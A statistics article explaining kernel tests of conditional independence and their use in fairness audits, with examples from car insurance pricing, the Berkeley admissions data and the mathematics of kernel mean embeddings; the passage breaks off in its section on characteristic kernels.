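# Kernel tests of conditional independence and their use in fairness audits

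## The audit question and the statistical background

A kernel test of conditional independence is a statistical method for judging whether two quantities are still related after accounting for a third. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two observations are. Measures of dependence built from these scores can detect relationships of nearly any shape, while older methods mainly detect linear ones. Researchers developed the tests largely for causal discovery, the task of working out from data which variables influence which. The tests also suit fairness audits, because a common complaint about automated decisions is that treatment still differs by race or sex among people who are alike in the respects that ought to matter.

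In car insurance, the audit question is whether two areas with the same accident risk but a different racial make-up pay the same premium. ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas*, published with Consumer Reports, compares premiums in pairs of areas. In View Park, an affluent and mostly minority part of Los Angeles, Safeco charged a 30-year-old woman with a safe driving record 13 percent more than in Woodland Hills, a predominantly white suburb with comparable risk. In Chicago, Geico quoted the same driver $409 in a mostly minority zip code and $338 in a largely white one, although insurers paid out less per car each year in the first (about $172) than in the second ($216). According to ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices*, a trade group for insurers had declared in 2015 that rates are "color-blind and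 solely based on risk".

A few striking pairs cannot settle that dispute. Anyone who searches several hundred zip codes for a bad pair will probably find one, whatever the insurer does. An audit has to cover all the zip codes at once, which requires three variables. X is the audited output, here the premium. A is the protected attribute, here the share of minority residents in the zip code. Z is the factor on which the insurer may treat people differently, called the conditioning variable, here accident risk. *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (Ritov, Sun and Zhao, 2017) sets up the insurance question in these terms. It uses 98,441 quotes, all for a single profile (a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry), so that differences between drivers could not explain differences in price. Its measure of risk is the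 average loss, which is the dollars that insurers paid on liability claims in a zip code divided by the number of insured cars there.

### Conditional independence

X and A are conditionally independent given Z, written X ⊥ A | Z, when someone who already knows Z learns nothing more about X by also learning A. For the insurer this means that a person who knows the risk of a zip code could not guess its premium any better after looking up its racial make-up. In symbols,

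P(X, A | Z) = P(X | Z) P(A | Z),

so that at each value of Z the joint distribution of X and A is the product of their separate distributions. An equivalent statement, closer to the way an auditor thinks, is P(X | A, Z) = P(X | Z).

In an invented example, half of all zip codes are low-risk and half are high-risk. In the low-risk half, 20 percent of zip codes are mostly minority and 10 percent are expensive; in the high-risk half, the figures are 60 and 50 percent. Conditional independence requires that 2 percent of the low-risk zip codes (0.2 × 0.1) and 30 percent of the high-risk ones (0.6 × 0.5) be both mostly minority and expensive. When the halves are pooled, 40 percent of the mostly minority zip codes are expensive, compared with about 23 percent of the others. An audit that ignored risk would therefore report a large racial gap, while one that conditioned on risk would report none.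 Pooling can also hide gaps, because gaps of opposite sign in the two halves can cancel. Which audit is right depends on whether accident risk is an acceptable reason to charge more, which statistics cannot settle.

### What a test does

In an auditor's sample of quotes, X and A will usually look slightly related even if they are conditionally independent. A hypothesis test is a rule for deciding when the relation is too strong to attribute to chance. It starts from a null hypothesis, here X ⊥ A | Z, and condenses the data into one number, the statistic, which tends to be large when the null hypothesis is false. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis if the statistic exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the auditor needs the null distribution, which describes how the statistic would vary from sample to sample if the null hypothesis were true. Many reports instead give a p-value, which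 is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a statistic at least as large as the observed one.

A Type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, which in an audit means wrongly accusing an insurer whose prices depend only on risk. The auditor chooses in advance the highest acceptable rate of such errors, called the level and often set at 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below that level. A Type II error is the failure to reject a false null hypothesis, and the power of a test is the probability of avoiding this error when the null hypothesis is false. Power is only meaningful if the test keeps its Type I error rate within the level, since a test that always rejects has a power of 1 but is useless. A p-value of 0.4 does not show that an insurer is fair, because the sample may have been too small to detect the dependence.

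A test can keep its false alarm rate within the chosen level in a stronger or a weaker sense, and the difference will matter for kernel tests. Under the stronger guarantee, which He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) call finite-sample valid level in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, the rate stays within the level at any sample size. Under the weaker guarantee, pointwise asymptotic level, this holds only in the limit of ever larger samples, and for each null distribution separately. Shah and Peters (2018) warn in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that, however large the sample, a test with only the weaker guarantee can still exceed the level by a fixed amount on some null distribution.

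For plain independence, with no Z, an auditor can easily get the strong guarantee by using a permutation test. The auditor keeps the premiums fixed, shuffles the minority shares among the zip codes, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times. Shuffling breaks any link between X and A without changing the set of values each takes. The p-value is the fraction of orders, including the original, whose statistic is at least as large as the original's. If X and A are independent, all these orders are equally likely, so the original's statistic lands in the top 5 percent at most 5 percent of the time. The argument works for any statistic and any sample size.

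### Why a continuous Z is hard

The permutation test still works when conditioning on a Z that takes few values. If a regulator sorted zip codes into two risk classes, the auditor would shuffle minority shares only among zip codes of the same class and otherwise proceed as before. With four zip codes in each class, this permits 4! × 4! = 576 orders, compared with 40,320 for eight zip codes without classes. Shah and Peters observe that for such a two-valued Z the problem reduces to combining two ordinary tests of independence, one at each value, and the finite-sample guarantee still holds.

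When risk is measured in dollars and cents, hardly any two zip codes share exactly the same average loss. Each "class" then holds a single zip code, the only permitted order is the original one, and the p-value is always 1. The test never rejects, whether or not premiums depend on minority share at equal risk. To detect such a dependence, the auditor has to treat zip codes with nearly equal risk as if their risk were equal. This requires a smoothness assumption, namely that the distributions of premiums and of minority shares change little when risk changes little.

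The most direct way to use the assumption is to cut the range of Z into bins and shuffle within each bin. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Kim et al., 2021) gives this procedure a theoretical basis. The difficulty is choosing the bin width. A bin from $170 to $220, for example, would hold both of the Chicago zip codes. Premiums should rise with risk across that bin. If minority shares also rise with risk, X and A move together within the bin, and risk fully explains why. Shuffling destroys this link, so the original order looks exceptional and the auditor raises a false alarm. Narrower bins reduce this danger, but they leave fewer records to shuffle, which lowers the test's power.

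Kim and colleagues let the number of bins grow in proportion to n^(2/5), where n is the number of records. For the 1,648 Californian zip codes in the insurance data, this gives about 19 bins, up to a constant factor. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in a follow-up also called *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, choose the bins after looking at the observed values of Z, and can even pair each record with a near neighbour. They prove that even bins of two records cause at most a constant loss of power when the joint distribution of X and A changes smoothly with Z. Their bound on false alarms still requires conditional distributions that are nearly constant within each bin. Other assumptions can replace smoothness, such as a known parametric model or a known distribution of X given Z. Some assumption is necessary, because Shah and Peters proved that for continuous Z, a test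 valid under every continuous null distribution has no useful power.

The number of bins also grows quickly with each added variable. An auditor who conditions on accident risk, traffic density and repair costs, with ten bins for each, has to divide 1,648 zip codes among a thousand cells.

### Why partial correlation is not enough

Regression avoids the need for bins. The classical method is partial correlation, which uses one straight line to predict X from Z and another to predict A from Z, then correlates the residuals, the parts of X and A that the lines leave unexplained. If X, A and Z are jointly Gaussian, the partial correlation is zero exactly when X ⊥ A | Z. Otherwise, it can be zero when X and A are dependent given Z, or nonzero when they are independent given Z (Spanhel and Kurz, 2015, *The partial copula*).

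Justus and Vieira (2026), in *Covariate-adjusted statistical dependence representation through partial copulas*, give an example that takes only a few lines. Let Z be standard normal, and let X and A each equal Z² plus independent normal noise of variance σ². Once Z is known, only the two noises remain, and they are unrelated, so X ⊥ A | Z holds. But Z² is as large for −2 as for 2, so neither X nor A has any linear correlation with Z. Both fitted lines are flat, the regressions remove nothing, and the partial correlation is just the ordinary correlation of X and A:

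Var(Z²) / (Var(Z²) + σ²) = 2 / (2 + σ²).

With σ² = 0.1, this is about 0.95. An auditor relying on it would see almost perfect dependence where there is none. In insurance, this could happen if premiums and minority shares were both high at the two ends of the risk scale and low in the middle.

The partial correlation can also be zero when X and A are conditionally dependent given Z. Let A be standard normal and independent of Z, and let X = A². Then A determines X completely, but their covariance is E[A³] = 0, so the partial correlation is zero.

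The problem also occurs in real data. In *Kernel Measures of Conditional Dependence*, Fukumizu, Gretton and colleagues (2008) analysed records of 35 patients in which, on medical grounds, clearance of the heart drug digoxin should be independent of urine flow given creatinine clearance. The partial correlation was 0.48 (p = 0.0037), a firm rejection of conditional independence. Their kernel measure, with a permutation test within bins of creatinine clearance, gave p = 0.924. A sample of 35 patients gives the test little power, so the high p-value is weak evidence by itself. However, the kernel approach did find digoxin clearance and urine flow related before conditioning (p = 0.023), which makes it less likely that the sample was too small to show anything.

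Replacing the straight lines with flexible curves and then testing whether the residuals are independent fixes the Z² example, but Shah and Peters show that this method can still reject a true null hypothesis. Let X = Z·N and A = Z·M, where Z, N and M are independent standard normal variables. Again, X ⊥ A | Z holds. The best prediction of either variable from Z is zero, so the residuals are X and A themselves. These are uncorrelated but not independent, since both spread out when Z is far from zero, and their squares have a covariance of 2. A good independence test would detect this dependence and reject the null hypothesis.

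The problem is the order of operations. If we square X first and then subtract the value predicted from Z, which is Z², the remainder is Z²(N² − 1). If we do the same for A, the two remainders are uncorrelated, as they should be. The kernel tests are based on the idea of transforming first and then removing the effect of Z, for every transformation one can think of.

### From Daudin to fairness audits

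The idea goes back to J. J. Daudin, who proved in *Biometrika* in 1980 that X ⊥ A | Z holds if and only if E[f(X, Z) g(A, Z)] = 0 for all functions f and g that have finite variance and average to zero at every value of Z. No one can check all such functions one by one. Fukumizu, Bach and Jordan (2003), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Supervised Learning with Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, the technical report behind a 2004 journal article, handled a very large family of functions together by expressing conditional independence through covariance operators, the counterparts of covariance matrices for spaces of functions. They wanted to compress a long list of predictors without losing information about the response, not to develop a test. The 2008 paper by Fukumizu and colleagues turned the operator into a measure of conditional dependence, but nobody knew that measure's distribution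 under the null hypothesis, so a test had to rely on shuffling within bins. Zhang, Peters and colleagues, in *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery*, first published in 2011, removed the need for bins by deriving a large-sample null distribution for a related statistic. Their procedure is called the kernel-based conditional independence (KCI) test. Six years later, Ritov and colleagues applied it to fairness, using the insurance quotes.

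## Conditional parity and the fairness criteria it covers

When a woman at a consulting firm complains that she earns less because of her sex, she compares herself with men in the same position, which implicitly allows the firm to pay other positions differently. Ritov and colleagues conclude from this example that a precise complaint of discrimination must name both the protected attribute A (here, sex) and the conditioning variable Z (here, position).

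Their definition turns the comparison into an equation. The output X satisfies parity with respect to A conditioned on Z = z if

L(X | A = a, Z = z) = L(X | A = a′, Z = z) for any two values a and a′,

where L denotes the distribution. If this holds at every z, X satisfies parity conditioned on Z, which is the same statement as X ⊥ A | Z. Any test of conditional independence is therefore also a test of conditional parity. The equation covers whole distributions, so a firm that pays senior men and women the same average salary but spreads the women's salaries more widely violates it. A can take many values or be continuous, like the minority share of a zip code.

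The comparison also requires values of Z that occur in both groups, and *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues, 2024) imposes the condition only at those values. If every partner of the firm is a man, parity does not restrict what partners earn.

### Special cases

Several well-known fairness criteria differ only in what they put in the places of X and Z.

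| Criterion | X | Z |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | decision or prediction | nothing |
| Conditional demographic parity | decision or prediction | a legitimate factor, such as income |
| Equalized odds | prediction | true outcome |
| Equal opportunity | prediction | true outcome, at its favourable value only |
| Sufficiency | true outcome | prediction |

Demographic parity requires the same distribution of outputs in every group, regardless of any other differences between the groups. It is also called statistical parity, group fairness or equal acceptance rate (*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, 2026). Ritov and colleagues think it suits the allocation of public goods, such as school places assigned by city lottery, but suits policing poorly. The American Civil Liberties Union found that an African American adult in Washington State was 2.8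 times as likely as an Anglo American adult to face a misdemeanor cannabis charge. That figure is not adjusted for cannabis use. If the rates of use differed, a police force that charged every user and nobody else would still violate demographic parity.

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, conditions on the true outcome. In the cannabis case, users must face the same chance of a charge whatever their race, and so must non-users. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means equal detection rates and equal false alarm rates across groups, and a perfect prediction always passes. Equal opportunity applies this requirement to only one of the two outcomes. A lender satisfies it if people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their race, even if the chances of people who would default differ. Sufficiency, which *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) lists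 beside the others, conditions on the prediction instead, so the true outcome must be equally frequent in each group among people with the same prediction.

These criteria can conflict. Suppose a yes-or-no prediction satisfies equalized odds, with a detection rate t and a false alarm rate f that are the same in both groups, and let π be the share of a group whose true outcome is positive. The share of the group that receives a positive prediction is then

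f + (t − f)π.

Two groups with different π get different shares of positive predictions unless t = f, and a prediction with t = f carries no information about the outcome. For example, with t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the share is 45 percent in a group with π = 0.5 and 24 percent in a group with π = 0.2. Equalized odds and demographic parity can therefore both hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is uninformative.

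*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite list of criteria can certify fairness. The proof represents the difference between the two groups' data distributions as a vector and each criterion as a measurement of that vector along one direction. The space has infinitely many dimensions, so even if every criterion on a finite list measures zero, the groups can still differ in a direction that none of them measures.

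A can also include several attributes at once. Lai and Guan (2024) point out in *FairICP* that a model can look fair on each attribute separately but be unfair on the combination. Suppose a bank approves 60 percent of Black women and white men but 40 percent of white women and Black men, and all four groups are equally large. The approval rate is then 50 percent for each sex and each race.

### What survives further processing

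If X satisfies parity conditioned on Z, then so does any function f(X). The proof takes one line. For any set B of possible values,

P(f(X) ∈ B | A = a, Z = z) = P(X ∈ f⁻¹(B) | A = a, Z = z),

where f⁻¹(B) is the set of all x that f sends into B. By assumption the right-hand side is the same for every a, so the left-hand side is too. The function may also use Z, or random numbers drawn independently of everything else. It may not use A, or other information that is related to A once X and Z are known. A bank that combines a fair credit score with the applicant's postcode loses the guarantee.

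For a lender, this means that a credit score with parity yields decisions with parity at any cut-off. Ritov and colleagues suggest applying the same idea one step earlier, by building predictors only on features that satisfy parity. They interpret a 2016 method for word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words) as an example of this. In a popular embedding trained on news articles, "engineer" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "homemaker". The method finds the directions in which pairs such as "actor" and "actress" differ and removes them. This projection is enough for parity if the features, A and Z are jointly Gaussian. Otherwise it can leave differences in spread or shape that a later predictor could use.

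Conversely, parity of f(X) does not imply parity of X. A constant f is a trivial counterexample. A more realistic one is a score that is normal with mean 0 in both groups, but with standard deviation 1 in the first and 2 in the second. A cut-off at 0 accepts half of each group, but a cut-off at 1 accepts 16 percent of the first and 31 percent of the second. An auditor who sees only accept-or-reject decisions therefore cannot confirm that the underlying score satisfies parity, and a lender who changes the cut-off needs a new audit. Comparing average scores would not reveal the disparity either, since both averages are 0. Ghassemi and colleagues note that many methods for continuous outputs equalize only the average.

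### The Berkeley admissions case

Neither parity with Z nor parity without Z implies the other. The standard example is the graduate division of the University of California, Berkeley, which in 1973 admitted about 44 percent of 8,442 male applicants and 35 percent of 4,321 female applicants. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell reported in *Science* in 1975 that the gap disappeared once they took departments into account. The figures for the six largest departments show why.

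| Department | Admission rate, men | Admission rate, women | Male applicants | Female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| Total | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

About half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, while only 7 percent of the women did. To remove the effect of this difference, the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* applies each sex's admission rates from the table to the same mix of departments. The adjusted rates are 39 percent for men and 43 percent for women, so the gap reverses.

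Conditional parity does not strictly hold in this table either. The 20-point gap in department A favours women and is about four standard errors, too large to put down to chance. But if every department had admitted men and women at its own overall rate, parity given department would hold exactly and the totals would still be roughly 45 and 30 percent. Conditional parity therefore does not imply demographic parity.

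Ghassemi and colleagues use a hypothetical loan process to show the converse, that demographic parity can hold even when men are approved more often than women at every income level. The process approves 80 percent of men and 60 percent of women with high incomes, 60 and 40 percent with medium incomes, and 40 and 20 percent with low incomes. Most of the women have high incomes and most of the men have low incomes, so the overall approval rate is 50 percent for each sex.

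The statistician William Kruskal argued that admission rates within the Berkeley departments do not show whether the admissions committees were biased if some unrecorded factor affects both the choice of department and the decision. His example was state of residence. If committees favoured residents, and the women who applied to a department were more often residents than the men who did, then equal admission rates could conceal a bias against women.

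Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, worked out what the data can establish about the direct effect of sex when such factors are allowed. This effect is how far admission rates would differ between women and men if everyone had to apply to a given department. The data give only a range for it. For department A, their formula and the figures for the six departments put the effect between 84 percentage points against women and 80 in their favour. They conclude that the fairness of the Berkeley admissions is "undecidable" from these data.

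Even without hidden factors, a decision can satisfy parity and still depend on sex. In an example by Bhadane and colleagues, a fair coin decides each case, but the applicant's sex and department together determine whether heads or tails means admission. Half of each group is admitted, so parity holds. Yet if any applicant had reported the other sex, the same coin toss in the same department would have led to the opposite decision.

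### Choosing Z

The definition leaves the choice of Z to the auditor, and a bad choice can make the result worthless. The simplest mistake is to include in Z everything the decision-maker used. Ritov and colleagues call a decision rule functionally blind if its result does not change with A when the other inputs stay the same. If Z contains all the other inputs to such a rule, Z determines X, so parity holds automatically.

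This is not reassuring when one of the inputs is a proxy for A, meaning a variable that predicts it. In segregated cities, zip code is a good proxy for race. An insurer that prices by zip code and never records race passes any audit that conditions on zip code, however much it charges in minority areas. Such an audit can still detect the direct use of race, but it cannot detect the same result produced through zip code. To detect that, the auditor has to limit Z to factors that justify a difference in price, such as accident risk.

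A legitimate-looking factor can also be the product of discrimination. Suppose the consulting firm pays every senior employee $100,000 and every junior one $60,000, and promotes half of its men but only a tenth of its women. Pay exactly satisfies parity given position. Yet average pay is $80,000 for men and $64,000 for women, and the whole difference comes from promotions, which the audit doesn't examine because it conditions on position. Likewise, conditioning on department at Berkeley hides any gap that arose because a department had discouraged women from applying.

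Leaving Z empty brings back the problems of demographic parity. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) stresses that the mathematical relation cannot justify the choice of conditioning variables, and that earlier work bases that choice on law or domain knowledge. Courts make such choices. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employer had required a high school diploma for its better-paid jobs, which excluded Black workers more often than white ones. An audit conditioned on diplomas would not have flagged this disparity. The US Supreme Court held that the requirement had no business justification, which in effect removed the diploma from Z.

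### The dispute over equalized odds

In prediction, the true outcome is an obvious choice for Z. Conditioning on it gives equalized odds, which tolerates real differences between groups and does not penalize accuracy. It also equalizes error rates across groups, so people who will repay a loan or avoid accidents do not face more false alarms because of their group. Ritov and colleagues nevertheless think equalized odds can be too strict, and they support this with an example about disabled drivers.

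Suppose an insurer predicts accidents from driving records alone. Driving ability affects both the record and the chance of an accident. It also affects disability, because poor drivers have more accidents and some accidents disable people. Suppose half of all drivers are poor and half are good, with accident rates of 40 and 10 percent over the coming year, and that 20 percent of the poor drivers and 5 percent of the good ones are disabled. If the records reveal ability perfectly and the insurer labels exactly the poor drivers "high risk", the label applies to 73 percent of the disabled drivers who will have no accident and 36 percent of the other drivers who will have none. This violates equalized odds by a wide margin, although the insurer never looks at disability and treats any two drivers of equal driving ability alike.

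The gap in error rates arises because accidents are an imperfect measure of driving ability. Many poor drivers get through a year without an accident, so even among accident-free drivers, a disabled driver is more likely to be a poor one. Ritov and colleagues regard the prediction as non-discriminatory because disability has no causal influence on it. A defender of equalized odds could reply that a disabled driver who will have no accident is still twice as likely to pay a surcharge. The insurer's defence also depends on the assumed direction of causation. If the police stopped disabled drivers more often for the same behaviour, these drivers' records would overstate their risk, and the same gap in error rates would result from discrimination.

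Enforcing equalized odds also reduces accuracy. When the groups' scores have different distributions, equalizing the error rates usually means adding random noise to the scores, generally for both groups. In a simulated example by Ritov and colleagues, the Brier score (the mean squared error of a probability forecast) rose from 0.190 to 0.209 in one group and from 0.182 to 0.200 in the other. Most of this increase came from reducing the output to two categories, which by itself gave 0.206 and 0.199, so equalized odds itself added little error in this example.

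### Counterfactual fairness

The driver example suggests conditioning on something other than observed outcomes. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares a person with the same person in an imagined world where A is different. A US court described the central question in employment discrimination in similar terms in 1996: whether the employer would have acted the same had the employee been of a different race. Formally, given the evidence E about a person, the prediction must satisfy

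L(X_{A←a} | E = e) = L(X_{A←a′} | E = e),

where X_{A←a} is the prediction that would result if someone set A to a and let the consequences run through the other variables.

Ritov and colleagues fit counterfactual fairness into their scheme by imagining a world in which A is assigned at random. Counterfactual fairness is then parity of the prediction in that world, conditional on the evidence from the real one. They also define equalized counterfactual odds, which is equalized odds in the imagined world. In the driver example, assigning disability at random removes its link with ability, so the prediction no longer varies with disability and the criterion holds.

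Counterfactual fairness requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable arises from the others, which data alone cannot fully determine. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) gives a simple example. Let A be membership in one of two groups, W a test score that is normally distributed within each group, and X = (W − μ_A)/σ_A the score standardized within the group. X has the same distribution in both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on ρ, the correlation between the scores the same person would get as a member of each group. If ρ = 1, everyone would have the same standardized score in either group, and X is fair. If ρ = 0.5, someone one standard deviation above the mean in one group would on average be only half a standard deviation above it in the other, and X is unfair.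 Nobody observes both scores for one person, so every value of ρ fits the data equally well, and even an experiment that assigned A at random would not reveal it. A conditional independence test can therefore check observable forms of parity, but it can check counterfactual ones only to the extent that the assumed causal model is correct.

### Approximate parity and individual fairness

Real decisions rarely satisfy parity exactly. For a protected attribute with separate categories, Ritov and colleagues define ε-conditional parity at Z = z by

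d(L(X | A = a, Z = z), L(X | A = a′, Z = z)) ≤ ε for all a and a′,

where d is a distance between distributions. A common choice is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For a yes-or-no decision this is just the gap in rates, which in the Berkeley table is 0.20 in department A and between 0.01 and 0.05 in the others.

Ghassemi and colleagues emphasize that summarizing these gaps in one number requires choosing weights. The largest gap is 0.20. The average is 0.058 if every department counts equally and 0.064 if departments are weighted by their number of applicants. The choice of distance also matters. Under total variation, further processing of X can never widen a gap, so approximate parity, like exact parity, is preserved. Under the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution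 into the other, converting monthly premiums into annual ones makes the gap twelve times as large.

Conditional parity compares groups of people who share the same Z. Individual fairness, a criterion of Dwork and colleagues from 2012, compares people who are merely similar. It requires for any two individuals i and j that

d(L(X_i), L(X_j)) ≤ ε D(i, j),

where D measures how different the two are in the respects that matter. An insurer whose premium doubles when the average loss in a zip code rises from $199 to $200 can satisfy conditional parity given risk, since parity never compares two different values of Z, but it violates individual fairness under any D that treats those zip codes as nearly alike. Parity also allows a bank to pick arbitrarily among applicants with the same income, as long as the choice is unrelated to A.

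Individual fairness, the stricter criterion, depends on D, and there is no agreed measure of how similar two people are. Dwork and colleagues suggested that a regulator or civil rights organizations might propose one and refine it over time. If D is zero for any two people with the same Z, individual fairness requires the bank to treat them identically, and conditional parity follows. Whoever sets D this way must decide which differences between people count, and an auditor makes the same decision when choosing Z.

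## Kernels, mean embeddings and the conditions for finite expectations

A kernel provides a large family of functions whose averages and covariances are inner products, which makes it possible to handle the many functions in Daudin's criterion together.

### Features and kernels

Suppose an auditor wants to compare premiums through their averages and the averages of their squares. The auditor can record each premium x as a feature vector φ(x) = (x, x²). The kernel is the inner product of two such vectors:

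k(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩ = xx′ + x²x′².

For premiums of 1 and 2, in thousands of dollars, the feature vectors are (1, 1) and (2, 4), and the kernel equals 2 + 4 = 6.

The two features generate all functions of the form f(x) = ax + bx². If the coefficients (a, b) represent f, then the value of f at x is also an inner product:

⟨f, φ(x)⟩ = ax + bx² = f(x).

This equation is the reproducing property. The feature vector φ(x) is also in the family, as the function that sends t to k(x, t) = xt + x²t², so many texts write it as k(x, ·). A reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) is a family of functions that has an inner product and this property, and that contains the limits of its convergent sequences. Its functions may need infinitely many coefficients.

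The norm of f is ‖f‖ = √⟨f, f⟩, here √(a² + b²), and the squared length of φ(x) is k(x, x). Because an inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality),

|f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ √k(x, x).

Two functions that are close in norm are therefore close at every point. This is not true in L²(P), the space of all functions with finite variance under a distribution P. If P is continuous, changing a function's value at one point does not change its norm.

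An auditor can also start from k without writing down the features. In 1950 Aronszajn proved that a symmetric function k is the kernel of exactly one RKHS if it is positive definite, meaning that Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≥ 0 for any points xᵢ and any real numbers cᵢ. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2016) illustrates how this reduces computation with the kernel ⟨x, x′⟩ᵈ, whose features are all ordered products of d entries of x. With ten variables and d = 5 there are 100,000 features, but computing the kernel only requires taking a ten-term inner product and raising it to the fifth power.

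The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2σ²),

where the bandwidth σ sets how near two premiums must be to count as similar. Its feature list is infinite. For σ = 1, expanding the exponential gives the features e^(−x²/2) xⁿ/√n! for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

### The mean embedding and when it exists

The mean embedding μ of a distribution is its average feature. In the two-feature example μ = (E X, E X²), and the average of any f in the family is E f(X) = a E X + b E X² = ⟨μ, f⟩. The general definition keeps this equation: μ is the element of the RKHS for which

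⟨μ, f⟩ = E f(X) for every f in the RKHS.

Choosing f = k(t, ·) gives μ(t) = E k(X, t), the average similarity between t and a random draw of X.

Such an element need not exist. Muandet and colleagues prove that it does if E√k(X, X) is finite. The inequality for |f(x)| gives

|E f(X)| ≤ E|f(X)| ≤ ‖f‖ E√k(X, X),

so the map from f to E f(X) is a bounded linear functional: it is linear, and its output is at most a fixed multiple of ‖f‖. By the Riesz representation theorem, every bounded linear functional on a Hilbert space is the inner product with some fixed element, and here that element is μ.

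Since √k(x, x) is the length of φ(x), the condition says that the average length of the features is finite. As Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó recall in *Unbounded Characteristic and Universal Kernels* (2026), this is necessary and sufficient for the average of the features to exist as a Bochner integral, the standard extension of the integral to vector-valued functions. The defining equation can hold under a slightly weaker condition. For example, let X be a positive integer that equals n with probability proportional to 1/n², and let k(m, n) be n² if m = n and 0 otherwise. The average length is then proportional to the sum of 1/n, which is infinite, yet E f(X) is still a bounded functional of f. Such cases are rare enough that most authors assume a finite E√k(X, X). The features must also be measurable, which *Gaussian mixture models in Hilbert spaces via kernel methods* (2026) derives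 from a continuous kernel on a separable space, such as the real line.

In practice the auditor estimates μ by averaging the features of the sample. For n independent records, the root-mean-square distance between this estimate and μ is

√((E k(X, X) − ‖μ‖²) / n).

A Gaussian kernel has k(x, x) = 1, so the error is at most 1/√n, however many variables x contains. For 1,648 independent records, it would be at most 0.025. According to Muandet and colleagues, no estimator can improve on the 1/√n rate in the worst case.

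### What a finite E k(X, X) adds

The error formula contains E k(X, X) instead of E√k(X, X). Requiring E k(X, X) to be finite is the stronger condition, because the square of E√k(X, X) is at most E k(X, X). It ensures that every function in the RKHS is square integrable, since

E f(X)² ≤ ‖f‖² E k(X, X),

and therefore that covariances between such functions are finite.

It also ensures that covariance operators exist. The cross-covariance operator Σ_XA turns a function g of A into a function of X in such a way that ⟨f, Σ_XA g⟩ = cov(f(X), g(A)). Apart from a correction for the means, it is an average of products of the features of X and A. Each product has length √(k_X(X, X) k_A(A, A)), and by Cauchy–Schwarz the average length is at most

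√(E k_X(X, X) · E k_A(A, A)).

If both expectations are finite, the operator exists and has a finite Hilbert–Schmidt norm, which the test measures. Ritov and colleagues therefore assume that E k is finite for each of X, A and Z, although a weaker condition would be enough for the embeddings alone.

With a bounded kernel, both conditions hold for every distribution. With an unbounded one, they depend on how heavy the tails of X are.

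| Kernel | k(x, x) | Finite for the embedding | Finite for the covariance operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, xx′ | x² | E\|X\| | E X² |
| Quadratic, (xx′ + 1)² | (x² + 1)² | E X² | E X⁴ |
| Exponential, exp(xx′) | exp(x²) | E exp(X²/2) | E exp(X²) |
| Gaussian | 1 | always | always |

Insurance premiums can have heavy tails. Suppose that, in suitable units, the share of premiums above x is x^(−1.5) for every x ≥ 1, which is a Pareto distribution with index 1.5. The average premium is 3, so the mean embedding exists for a linear kernel. But E X² is infinite, so the covariance operator, which for a linear kernel is multiplication by the variance, does not exist. An auditor could easily overlook this because any sample has a finite variance. The sample variance typically grows like n^(1/3), where n is the sample size, so a sample a thousand times as large would have about ten times the variance.

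The covariance of this premium with the minority share A does exist, because A lies between 0 and 1 and so |XA| can't exceed |X|. This shows that a finite E k(X, X) is sufficient but not necessary for the cross-covariance operator to exist. But when E k(X, X) is infinite, the estimated covariance generally lacks the normal large-sample distribution that p-values rely on.

A Cauchy variable, with density 1/(π(1 + x²)), has infinite E|X|, so with a linear kernel neither its mean embedding nor its covariance operator exists. More data do not help, because the average of n independent Cauchy draws has the same distribution as a single draw.

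A distribution with thin tails can also lack a mean embedding under the exponential kernel. If X is normal with mean 0, E exp(X²/2) is finite only when the variance is below 1. If an auditor takes the routine step of standardizing a normally distributed premium to variance 1, the embedding does not exist.

The simplest remedy is a bounded kernel. However, a Gaussian kernel gives a similarity close to zero both to premiums ten bandwidths apart and to premiums a hundred bandwidths apart, so it takes little account of how extreme a large premium is. Alternatively, the auditor can take logarithms. The logarithm of the Pareto premium has an exponential distribution, whose moments are all finite. Since the logarithm is one-to-one, X ⊥ A | Z holds for the log premium exactly when it holds for the premium.

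### Characteristic kernels

An embedding that exists may still omit most of the information about the distribution. With a linear kernel, the embedding is only the mean, so the two groups whose credit scores are normal with mean 0 but standard deviations of 1 and 2 have the same embedding, 0. The quadratic kernel also captures the second moment, so it distinguishes these groups. It does not distinguish a standard normal score from one that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, because both have the same mean and variance.

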